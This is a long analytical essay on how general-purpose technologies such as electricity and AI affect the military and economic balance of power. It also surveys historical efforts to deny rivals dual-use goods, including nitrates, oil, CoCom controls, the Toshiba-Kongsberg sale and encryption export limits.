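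Governments can classify a component instead of the whole product. The revised inverter rule applies only to devices that can feed power into the grid and that have, or can accept, a part for remote communication or control. Hackers can't use the same route into an inverter that lacks this part. Similarly, the government needed only one grade of Avtex's rayon yarn. But controls on components can reach far into civilian industry. The FCC's list of critical drone components includes motors, batteries and cameras, according to the law firm Steptoe, so a company that assembles drones in America may still have trouble with its suppliers.

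Governments can also set a performance level, as the American chip rules do. This leaves ordinary versions of a product unrestricted and gives manufacturers a number to check. But the number has to measure the relevant capability, and someone has to keep it up to date. Japan's limit on the PlayStation 2 was based on the value of the shipment, which does not show whether a console could guide a missile. The proposed American drone rule sets a level for weight but none for thermal camera performance, so even a small drone with a crude thermal camera would count as military-grade.

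The remaining option is to classify the user or the use, as China does by banning exports of civilian drones for military purposes. This approach can restrict a product that most people use harmlessly without denying it to everyone. But it works only if the seller knows who the buyer is and what the buyer will do, which is difficult when the product can be resold online. Classifying by user can also produce odd results. If the FCC's proposal takes effect, an importer could bring in a foreign thermal-imaging drone for federal firefighters but not for the county fire brigade working beside them, because the proposal exempts drones imported for the federal government but not those for local authorities.

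## How general-purpose technologies have changed the balance of power

Electricity changed armed forces through dozens of uses, few of them weapons, whereas Japanese officials worried about the PlayStation 2 because of one feature, its fast image processing. Electricity's effect on the balance of power is therefore hard to trace to any one battle or invention, and scholars of military technology have mostly studied narrower subjects, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons.

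In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe propose a theory of *general-purpose military transformations*. They borrow from the economics of general-purpose technologies and treat the branches of the armed forces like the sectors of an economy. They expect a general-purpose technology to have broad effects, because it improves many military activities at once, and slow ones, because each branch needs new skills, equipment and procedures before it benefits. They also expect an indirect effect, because the technology makes factories more productive, and a country with productive factories can make more and better weapons. To support this last step, they cite Michael Beckley's analysis of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, in which countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

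Ding and Dafoe also expect a general-purpose technology to give the advantage to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Civilians have far more uses for such a technology than soldiers do, so most of the research, engineers and technical standards are civilian. A state can maintain a nuclear arsenal without a large civilian nuclear industry, but no army can build an electrical industry of its own. If the countries with the strongest armies also have the strongest industries, the theory predicts that the technology will widen their lead.

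### Death rays and searchlights

Late nineteenth-century writers expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. An 1889 article described hypothetical engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and the inventor of the Gatling gun claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* described a future war, set in 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up the enemy's ammunition stores without warning.

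Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights that guarded harbours and forts against night attack, for telephones and radio, and for firing guns, though nobody used it to build a death ray. In 1892, an American ordnance engineer remarked that probably nobody at the time of the Civil War had an imagination "sufficiently elastic" to foresee what electricity would become. On dreadnoughts, the large battleships that navies began building in the 1900s, electrical range finders and communications let officers control the heavy guns from a central position and hit targets much further away. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines at sea. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

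Electricity's indirect effect came through mass production. During the First World War, the American War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial centres so that factories making war materials would have enough. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. This is the weakest part of Ding and Dafoe's evidence because it does not isolate the effect of electricity. The United States also had more workers, oil and steel, and its factories were out of reach of enemy bombers.

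To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe traced when armed forces introduced particular electrical devices, first used them in war, and adopted them widely.

| | Introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio on ships | 1900, British navy | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, British navy |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938, German air force |
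| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, British navy | First World War | Half the British battle fleet had centrally directed firing by 1914 |
| Electrically powered miniguns | 1950s, United States | 1960s, Vietnam | 1960s, United States |

The dates for radio fit the theory well. The British navy adopted radio widely about 26 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the German air force did so 50 years after. Some of the delay was political. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board ship.

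The dates for guns are less convincing. Ding and Dafoe name the alternating-current motor of 1886 as the related invention, but the British navy had introduced electric firing more than a decade before that. They also include the minigun, a machine gun with rotating barrels, which dates from after the Second World War. By their own account, electricity's transformation of the military was over by then, so including the minigun overstates the delay.

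### Dependence on civilian industry

Before the First World War, the US Army found it hard to keep electricians. It paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Even leading armed forces relied on volunteer reserves of technicians to maintain and develop their electrical equipment.

The army also had to give up its own electrical standard. Until 1898, the American military preferred direct current, which flows in one direction, for its projects. Civilian companies were moving to alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second and is easier to send over long distances. The army ran separate direct-current systems in its coastal forts, and these became more expensive to maintain. It eventually switched to alternating current because it could not electrify widely without using the same system as commercial suppliers.

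Ding and Dafoe compared Britain and Russia to test whether civilian industry explains which armed forces gained most from electricity. Russia was a first-rank power in 1914, and other governments thought its military strength was growing quickly. But it took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Russian electrical firms imported their high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and they could not make their own when the war cut off supplies.

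Poor communications contributed to Russia's defeat at the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, when German forces captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the expertise to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans knew their marching orders in detail. George Back, an American signals officer, and the historian George Thompson attributed the defeat largely to "an almost total lack of signal communication". Other historians put more weight on Russia's hurried mobilisation and on poor cooperation between its two commanders, though better communications would also have helped the commanders cooperate.

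The Russian armed forces had tried hard to electrify, sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising domestic firms. They had real successes. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian navy's mine school. In 1904 the Russians were the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. Each of these successes needed only a small group of experts, but electrifying a whole army needed thousands of competent technicians, which Russia lacked.

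For Britain, Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than 8,000 men in Middlesex who appealed against conscription between 1916 and 1918. Among those who argued that their civilian work was more useful to the country, there were far more electrical workers than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines. This suggests that Britain had many electricians whose work mattered to the war, but the numbers also depend on which industries were in Middlesex.

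### Submarines as a control case

Russia was poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been slower to accept new ideas. Either could explain the gap in electrification, even if the electrical industry played no special role. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which entered service in the same period but had hardly any civilian uses. If poverty or conservatism had been the main obstacle, Russia should have fallen equally far behind in submarines.

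Russia seems to have kept closer pace with foreign navies in submarines. Its navy had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, and some classes were as good as the best foreign ones. In 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the world's first minelaying submarine. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in total, and Russian Bars-class submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships. Russia's civilian shipyards were weak, but a submarine service could operate with fairly few specialists.

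The Baltic figures are a poor measure of the two navies because Britain had sent only a small flotilla there. Submarines also partly depended on electricity, since they ran on electric motors under water. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines and that the war exposed this weakness. But this overlap should have made Russian submarines worse and narrowed the contrast Ding and Dafoe were looking for, so finding a contrast anyway counts slightly in their favour.

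One case is enough to disprove the claim that general-purpose technologies always help weaker armies catch up, but not to establish how often they fail to. Ding and Dafoe accept that their study is only a starting point. Germany would have been a useful addition because it had a larger electrical industry than Britain, yet Britain was more successful at radio intelligence at sea. Evidently, a strong industry did not by itself determine who used a particular application best.

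Lessons from electricity may also not apply well to other technologies. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if artificial intelligence followed electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the slow early period could last until around the 2050s. But they mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones, so the estimate is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

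### Do commercial technologies narrow the gap?

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to make armies more equal. In *Technological change and international relations* (2019), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that a technology's effects depend partly on the technology itself and partly on how far the public sector drives innovation. He contrasts general-purpose technologies with "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which have high fixed costs and need heavy government involvement. He expects general-purpose technologies to have a greater levelling effect because they have lower entry costs and private firms develop them.

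Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains how commercial technologies could level the balance of power between countries. Companies sell new technology abroad, and the prospect of profit encourages foreign firms to copy it. Governments can then get the technology more easily from firms in their own countries. In the nineteenth century, for example, merchants' demand for fast freight helped pay for dense railway networks in many countries. Railways also let armies move large forces, but no country could keep a lasting advantage in them.

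Horowitz describes two possible effects of AI on the balance of power. If armies can adapt commercial AI, it will probably spread fast and narrow the gaps between them. If the most valuable military systems have no civilian counterpart, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the leading powers could pull further ahead. Software for coordinating a battle at machine speed might have no civilian counterpart, since few businesses need anything like it.

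The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Horowitz and Drezner ask how quickly countries can obtain a technology, whereas Ding and Dafoe ask how thoroughly an army uses it. For Ding and Dafoe, buying one dynamo would not count as electrification. Horowitz agrees that possession is not enough. He notes that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together to move and concentrate its forces rapidly. In 1940, France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany combined them much more effectively.

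Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about how long a technological lead lasts and what a country needs to catch up. Horowitz emphasises cost and the willingness of armed forces to reorganise. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. Britain had enough industry to keep up, but it fell behind the American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Ding and Dafoe argue that an army's willingness to change achieves little if the country has too few engineers, as happened in Russia.

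Evidence from recent wars and procurement does not settle the question. Camera drones quickly reached both armies in Ukraine, as well as armed groups without any industry, which fits the levelling view. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz treats this use of drones as part of a broader trend towards "precise mass", or large numbers of cheap but accurate weapons. But a drone is a single product, and an army can buy one without changing much else. The United States has an exceptionally strong AI industry, yet Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow its armed forces' adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as the main example. This fits poorly with a simple version of Ding and Dafoe's theory, though they say an army needs good links to industry as well as a good industry nearby.

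A better test would compare many armed forces over several decades and measure how widely each one used a technology, rather than when it first bought it. The most informative cases would be rich countries that can buy from foreign suppliers but have little civilian industry of their own. Horowitz and Drezner would have the better argument if these countries' armies caught up within a few years of the technology going on general sale, and Ding and Dafoe would have the better argument if the armies owned the equipment but used it in only a few units.

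Such a test would also need a measure of the links between armies and industry. Ding's working paper *The Best of Both Worlds?* proposes one, based on how far the military and commercial sectors share research, technical knowledge, facilities and investment. China is well behind the United States by this measure, although many people in Washington believe that China has a decisive advantage in this area.

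The comparison would also have to allow for international politics. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) examined the adoption of technologies over two hundred years and found that countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated among states. They attribute this to competition, because governments that fear attack or coercion have more reason to promote new technology. A technology might therefore spread quickly because it is commercial, or because it appeared at a time of intense rivalry.

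### Inventing first or spreading widely

Military power depends on wealth in the long run, and Horowitz, Drezner and Ding all treat economic growth as one of the main ways technology changes relations between states. The usual explanation is the *leading-sector theory*, in which one country pioneers a new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and its firms dominate that industry while it is growing fastest. Their profits make the country richer than its rivals, and eventually more powerful. Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summarises the historical claim as power through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A book review for the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, with popularising the theory.

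Ding disputes this account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the largest gains come decades after the invention, when many ordinary industries have learned to use a general-purpose technology. The country that benefits most may not have invented it. To benefit, a country needs *skill infrastructure*, Ding's term for education and training that give large numbers of engineers a working knowledge of the technology. Redesigning thousands of workplaces takes many competent engineers, even if a few brilliant scientists can make the original breakthrough.

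The two theories direct attention to different industries in the same historical periods.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, First Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery in many industries | Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands |
| United States, before 1914 | New industries such as chemicals, where Germany excelled | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
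| Japan, 1980s and 1990s | Consumer electronics and semiconductors | Computers throughout the economy | Japan did not overtake the United States |

Ding argues in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy raised Britain's productivity more than cotton, its most spectacular new industry, did. The skills this required came partly from mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures, and from associations that brought engineers together with scientists and entrepreneurs.

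The theories differ more over the period before the First World War. Germany had outstanding chemists and led the world in much of the chemical industry, so on the leading-sector view it was well placed to take Britain's position. The United States became the productivity leader instead. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which let American factories make standard parts that fitted together without hand finishing. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, summarizing his argument in a 2025 *Asia Policy* roundtable (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*), write that the United States even gained more from chemistry than Germany did in some respects, because it applied basic chemical processes across many industries.

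Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector theory predicted a change that did not happen. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and were very strong in semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. But computers spread more slowly through the rest of the Japanese economy, especially services. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had almost twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005. Ding connects the American lead to university computer science, which trained a broad base of software engineers.

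Ding also tests his explanation against two others, one based on external threats and one on differences between national forms of capitalism. He uses statistics from a larger group of countries to check whether those with stronger software engineering skills also use computers more widely. In a separate article, *The Diffusion Deficit* (2023), he adds the early post-war Soviet Union to his historical cases and argues that a country's capacity to spread inventions predicts its long-term growth better than its capacity to produce them.

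### Could Japan ever have overtaken America?

The political scientist David Kang doubts that slow computerisation was the main reason for Japan's failure. He argues that Japan had too few people. By his figures, Japan had 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States had 350 million, so Japan would have needed about three times America's output per person to match total American output. His American figure is too high, since the United States had about 250 million people in 1990, but Japan would still have needed about twice America's output per person.

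Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger. He writes that in the first half of the 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent. These percentages cannot come from the same measure. Japan had about half of America's population, so with 85 per cent of American output per person, its economy would have been a little over 40 per cent as large. The 71 per cent figure probably reflects the strong yen of the time, which made Japanese output look larger in dollars.

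Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to become the world's largest economy, whatever it did with computers. The Japanese case is better evidence about productivity, which is what Ding says he set out to explain. Japan could have become more productive per person than the United States, and the fact that its export industries didn't bring this about still counts against the leading-sector theory. Kang instead attributes Japan's failure to catch up to complacency in its politics and society, which he thinks delayed economic reforms. He notes that the economy grew by only about 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. Slow computerisation could have been one result of that complacency rather than a separate cause.

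Kang applies the same reasoning about population to China. With four times as many people as the United States, China needs only a quarter of America's output per person to have an equally large economy. Ding objects that size alone is a poor measure of power, because a large population also needs food, welfare and policing. He prefers Beckley's measure, which multiplies total output by output per person. If China's output per person is a fraction *r* of America's, its total output is 4*r* times America's, and its score on Beckley's measure is 4*r* × *r*, or 4*r*<sup>2</sup>, times America's. At Kang's threshold of *r* = 0.25, the two economies are the same size, but China's score is only a quarter of America's. To match America's score, China would need *r* = 0.5, or half of America's output per person.

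Ding puts China's economy at about 65 per cent of America's, which implies an *r* of about 0.16 and a score of about 0.11. Adjusting for China's lower prices would raise the score considerably, so the size of the gap depends on the method. Kang also cites Ding's own figure that rising productivity accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. This is evidence that China was improving quickly, but Ding's reply concerns the size of the remaining gap.

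### Can the theory guide a government?

Wei and Solingen ask how to recognise effective skill infrastructure before knowing which country will succeed. Ding's examples range from evening lectures to computer science degrees. If historians can identify the right institutions only in hindsight, the theory will fit every case without explaining any. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact arrangements, but answers that their function of widening access to engineering knowledge stayed the same while their form changed. This answer helps because a researcher can count engineers without waiting to see which economy grows faster. It does not establish which institutions a government should build, though Ding suggests that decentralised education systems may respond better to changing demand.

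Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but doubts that Ding's theory is much use for decisions about the future. A government would have to recognise a general-purpose technology early, then pay for training whose benefits might not appear for decades, and few politicians plan that far ahead. For recognising such technologies, Ding points to work by Sergio Petralia, who counts how many classes of patent use vocabulary related to a given technology. This method is more promising than counting citations, since inventors may go on using the vocabulary of electricity long after they stop citing electrical patents. But a technology can also appear in many patents because it is fashionable, as nanotechnology once was.

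Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Spreading a technology creates losers as well as winners, and Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block that spread on purpose, citing the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy. Ding agrees that this needs more research. He suggests that policies to spread a technology are hard to defend politically because they help many people a little, whereas firms in a favoured industry have a strong reason to lobby for support.

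The historian Victor Seow questions how governments know whether a technology has spread. Official figures may record that a railway or a computer system exists without showing whether people use it well or maintain it. The same problem arises in the dispute over military levelling, where counting equipment can make a weak army look modern.

Ding replies to Drezner that research can at least tell leaders what to avoid. He thinks the leading-sector theory has led American policymakers to focus too much on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China. If a broad supply of engineers matters more, turning away Chinese students could harm the United States more than some of the leaks it is trying to prevent.

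## How states have tried to deny rivals dual-use goods

Ding has doubts about guarding against leaks, and in most of the famous attempts to keep useful goods from a rival, the rival eventually found a way around the restrictions. The time this took and the cost to each side varied widely.

### Nitrates and the First World War

Armies needed nitrates for explosives, but nitrates were also a fertiliser. Before 1914 the explosives industry took only a fifth of Chile's nitrate exports, according to *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014). Chile's share of the world's nitrogen fell from almost four-fifths in the 1890s to just over half by 1913. But Chilean nitrate was still the cheapest source of the nitric acid needed to make explosives, and Germany bought about a third of Chile's exports.

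Britain could control the sea route from Chile, although it did not own the deposits. At first a German squadron off the Chilean coast held up shipments to Britain and its allies. The Royal Navy sank most of that squadron near the Falkland Islands on 8 December 1914, and from 1915 Germany received none of Chile's exports.

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had foreseen the danger in 1903, when he wrote that "without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless". *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) describes how little the army had prepared. German generals expected to defeat France quickly, and the shortage became urgent only when the front stalled in September 1914. More than 20,000 tons of saltpetre that the Belgian army had abandoned at Antwerp gave them some time.

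Germany also had a substitute almost ready. In September 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant at Oppau that made ammonia for fertiliser using nitrogen from the air. The process, which Fritz Haber had worked out in his laboratory, combines nitrogen with hydrogen at high temperature and about 200 times normal air pressure. BASF's chemists ran more than 2,000 tests to find a cheap catalyst, and its engineers had to design a steel vessel that would not become brittle when exposed to hot hydrogen.

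Making explosives also required turning ammonia into nitric acid. Ostwald had patented a way to do this by passing ammonia and air over platinum, but in peacetime it could not compete with Chilean nitrate. In October 1914 the chemist Emil Fischer advised the government to expand production of both ammonia and nitric acid anyway, and the state paid for large new plants.

Bastias Saavedra reports a common view that without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have run out of munitions and lost the war by 1915. Nobody can test that, but the blockade failed to stop German shell production. According to Caveman Chemistry, a popular history of the subject, Germany had imported about half its nitrogen from Chile in 1913, so the blockade still left farms and munitions factories competing for what remained.

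The Allies kept relying on Chile for nitrogen, "to a dangerously exclusive degree" according to *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922), while German submarines attacked their shipping. After the war they had to catch up with German chemistry, and synthetic nitrogen eventually displaced Chilean nitrogen. Germany was already making synthetic nitrogen when the blockade began, and the blockade gave it a reason to expand production regardless of price. A blockade ten years earlier might have had a very different result.

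### Oil and Japan in 1941

Japan had no comparable substitute for oil. It bought about four-fifths of its supply from the United States, and its programme to make fuel from coal had fallen far short of its targets. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States.

The 1941 US freeze on Japanese assets formally allowed oil sales to continue, but Japan now needed licences to export and pay for each shipment, as The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* (2013) explains. In practice the oil stopped. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024) sets out the two standard explanations. The historians Anderson and Utley agree that Roosevelt and his senior colleagues meant to let some oil through. Anderson blames a "bureaucratic tangle", while Utley blames Dean Acheson, the State Department official who led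 the committee on foreign funds and, in Utley's view, imposed an embargo on his own authority. On either account, officials below the president turned a partial restriction into a total one.

Japan expected its fuel oil to last about two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. To resume oil imports, it would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its troops from China and Indochina, which its leaders would not accept. The other large source within reach was the Dutch East Indies. Japan's navy attacked Pearl Harbor largely to keep the American fleet from interfering while Japanese forces seized South-East Asia.

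Historians disagree about how far the US embargo on Japan caused the war. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record, as summarised in the Star-Advertiser, calls Japan a "serial aggressor state" but also accuses the United States of "grievous miscalculation". He argues that the embargo made sense only as a way to weaken Japan before an inevitable war. In *The China Card*, Pash contrasts two older accounts. Charles Beard accused Roosevelt of secretly manoeuvring Japan into war, while Herbert Feis pointed to rigid diplomacy and infighting among officials.

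The evidence that the freeze affected the war's timing is stronger than the evidence that it caused the war. With stocks running down, Japanese commanders had good reason to fight soon if they were going to fight at all. According to JACAR, a Japanese state archive, belief grew in the army after the freeze that Japan was in danger of running out of resources. But Japan had been at war with China since 1937, and on 2 July 1941, before the freeze, its leaders resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

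Japan at first replaced the oil it had been denied by capturing the East Indies oilfields in early 1942, much as Germany had replaced denied imports with synthetic substitutes. Later in the war, American submarines sank so many tankers that little of the oil reached Japan. The fuel shortage eventually crippled the Japanese navy, but only after the United States had fought its way back across the Pacific.

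### An embargo that needed allies

The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc had to work in peacetime, without a naval blockade, so it depended on every major seller agreeing not to sell. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to coordinate these refusals. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) links CoCom's scope to NATO's military strategy. In the early 1950s, the alliance decided to rely on better technology as a "force multiplier", which meant controlling dual-use goods as well as weapons.

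CoCom kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. The dual-use list covered goods designed mainly for making or using weapons and goods that contained unique military know-how. It also covered goods that Communist countries lacked and were unlikely to be able to make, if the shortage held back their weapons production. This last criterion resembles Osgood's definition of a strategic good as one without a ready substitute.

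CoCom was weak. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Its decisions had to be unanimous, but no treaty bound members to follow them, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up less than 2 per cent of American exports but 2 to 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger European countries, so the Europeans had more to lose from a strict list of controlled goods.

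In a 1976 case, the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Officials refused because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers, then changed their minds on learning that France could supply similar ones. CoCom still rejected the sale because France, which had exported such presses without asking CoCom, had never admitted doing so. The rejection lost the American firm business without keeping the machines from the Soviet Union.

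Trade statistics suggest that cooperation between the United States and its allies rose and fell with political tension. *The Crumbling Embargo?*, a study of manufactured exports to the Soviet Union, reports that machinery trade between the Soviet bloc and America's allies grew rapidly in the 1960s, while the United States kept stricter controls. It finds that coordination was close and effective in the early 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In that period, according to the National Academies, CoCom members agreed to allow no exceptions for Soviet purchases of embargoed goods.

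### Quieter submarines

The most notorious breach began during this strict period. An American spy ring led by the naval officer John Walker had told Soviet officials that the US Navy could track their submarines by propeller noise. Smoother propellers are quieter, but cutting them requires machines that can move a tool along many axes at once.

In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation ordered four such machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, and the computers to guide them from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the sales. The machines cost $17.4 million, stood two storeys high and could work on nine axes simultaneously. CoCom rules banned sales of machines that could work on three or more. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and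 Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its equipment was for simpler machinery. In 1983 the Soviets also ordered four five-axis machines, which the seller disguised as drilling equipment.

Commercial rivalry seems to have been part of the motive. Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet offer in the mid-1970s, and Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes the company's frustration at what a competitor did next. Norway's enforcement was also thinly staffed. According to Wrubel, it had six officials overseeing export licences, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office.

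When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of reporters. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences, but only for supplying parts and software. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan's government did more damage to the company than the court did, by barring it from exporting to Communist countries for a year.

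Estimates of the military harm range from $1 billion to $100 billion. A Pentagon official told reporters that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in response. Darrow Godeski Merton, an American diplomat, writes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the $30 billion figure rested mainly on an exaggerated claim that the whole American nuclear submarine fleet would need replacing. American officials also contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. If it was before, the machines may have helped the Soviet navy build more quiet submarines, but they could not have caused the original improvement.

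### What caused the Soviet lag?

The Soviet Union fell behind in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more for internal memory, four to six for microprocessors, and over ten for the best magnetic storage, and predicted that the gap would widen. But the reasons it listed were all internal. Central planners could not respond to design changes, managers had no incentive to take risks, secrecy made laboratories repeat each other's work, and officials feared that computers would help dissidents.

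The same report describes a factory in Yerevan, Armenia, that a Japanese firm built to make a type of computer memory and handed over in 1976. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of capacity, because the Soviet metals it used were poor. The Japanese firm stopped making that kind of memory in 1976, so the Soviet Union had bought a complete plant for an outdated product.

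Merton also cites a 1975 survey that found many of the 4,000 photocopiers Xerox had sold to the Soviet Union standing idle, while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. A 1986 CIA report, also cited by Merton, put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind and described export controls as only "possibly" a cause. Ding's emphasis on diffusion fits this evidence well, since many Soviet organisations could not make good use of the technology they already had.

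Soviet agencies went to great lengths to get round Western export controls. Between 1976 and 1980 they met more than 3,500 requests from industry for Western equipment and documents, and by Soviet estimates about 70 per cent of the items acquired were under export control, according to the National Academies. These figures can support either side of the argument over whether the controls worked. The controls covered things the Soviet Union badly wanted, but it still got thousands of them.

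Copying also took time. Soviet versions of American microprocessors usually appeared four to seven years after the originals, by which time American firms had moved on to newer designs. Engineers who learn by copying foreign machines may never get ahead of them. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) argues that Western controls and the Soviet policies adopted in response together maintained and widened the technology gap in the 1960s.

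The Soviet lag was also uneven. US intelligence estimated in 1983 that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key military technologies and were about five years behind, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. The CIA's computer analysts also thought that high-priority military projects had enough computers, and that ordinary industry and the East European allies would go short. If so, the weapons programmes that the embargo was meant to hinder were better protected from it than the rest of the Soviet economy.

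### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Soldiers and spies had long been its main users, and until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. By then banks, software companies and online shops needed it too.

The US government set a performance limit on encryption exports. From 1992, companies could export some software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the 40-bit export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days,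 using mostly ordinary workstations. In 1997 a graduate student in California broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

The United States had no chokepoint it could use to keep encryption software from rivals. Academics had published the main ideas in the 1970s, and any competent programmer could turn them into software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called PGP and gave it away. It soon spread to computers abroad without being physically shipped. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case.

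Regulators also had trouble separating software from speech. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but not of a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later printed its entire source code as books, exported them legally, and had volunteers in Europe scan the pages back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own code, and in 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that the restrictions violated freedom of speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

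The United States also struggled to keep its allies' support for encryption controls. It persuaded the other Wassenaar states to keep some limits in 1998, but the following year Germany's government announced that it would support the free use of strong encryption. American software companies complained that the controls were driving customers to foreign competitors without improving security. President Clinton had moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 his administration let companies export most strong encryption products after a technical review.

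US export controls on encryption were of some use to intelligence agencies. Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it, but most people used whatever came with their browser, which for several years was weak. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption much more than they limited access for determined users, who were presumably the people whose messages American spies most wanted to read.

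Some of the harm from the 1990s limits on encryption exports came much later. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites and browsers, including American ones, would still accept the weak keys designed for export. An attacker could trick both sides of a connection into using them and then break the encryption.

Physical goods also reach rivals despite controls, but someone has to build each new machine, and the Soviet navy needed Japanese and Norwegian engineers to install its propeller-cutting machines. Once a program has been copied, further copies cost almost nothing. Cremean applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that many software controls would be ineffective and that even hardware controls have limited benefits.

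### Evidence beyond the famous cases

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often technology denial succeeds. Merton writes that governments have used export controls for 75 years but have seldom evaluated them rigorously. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much.

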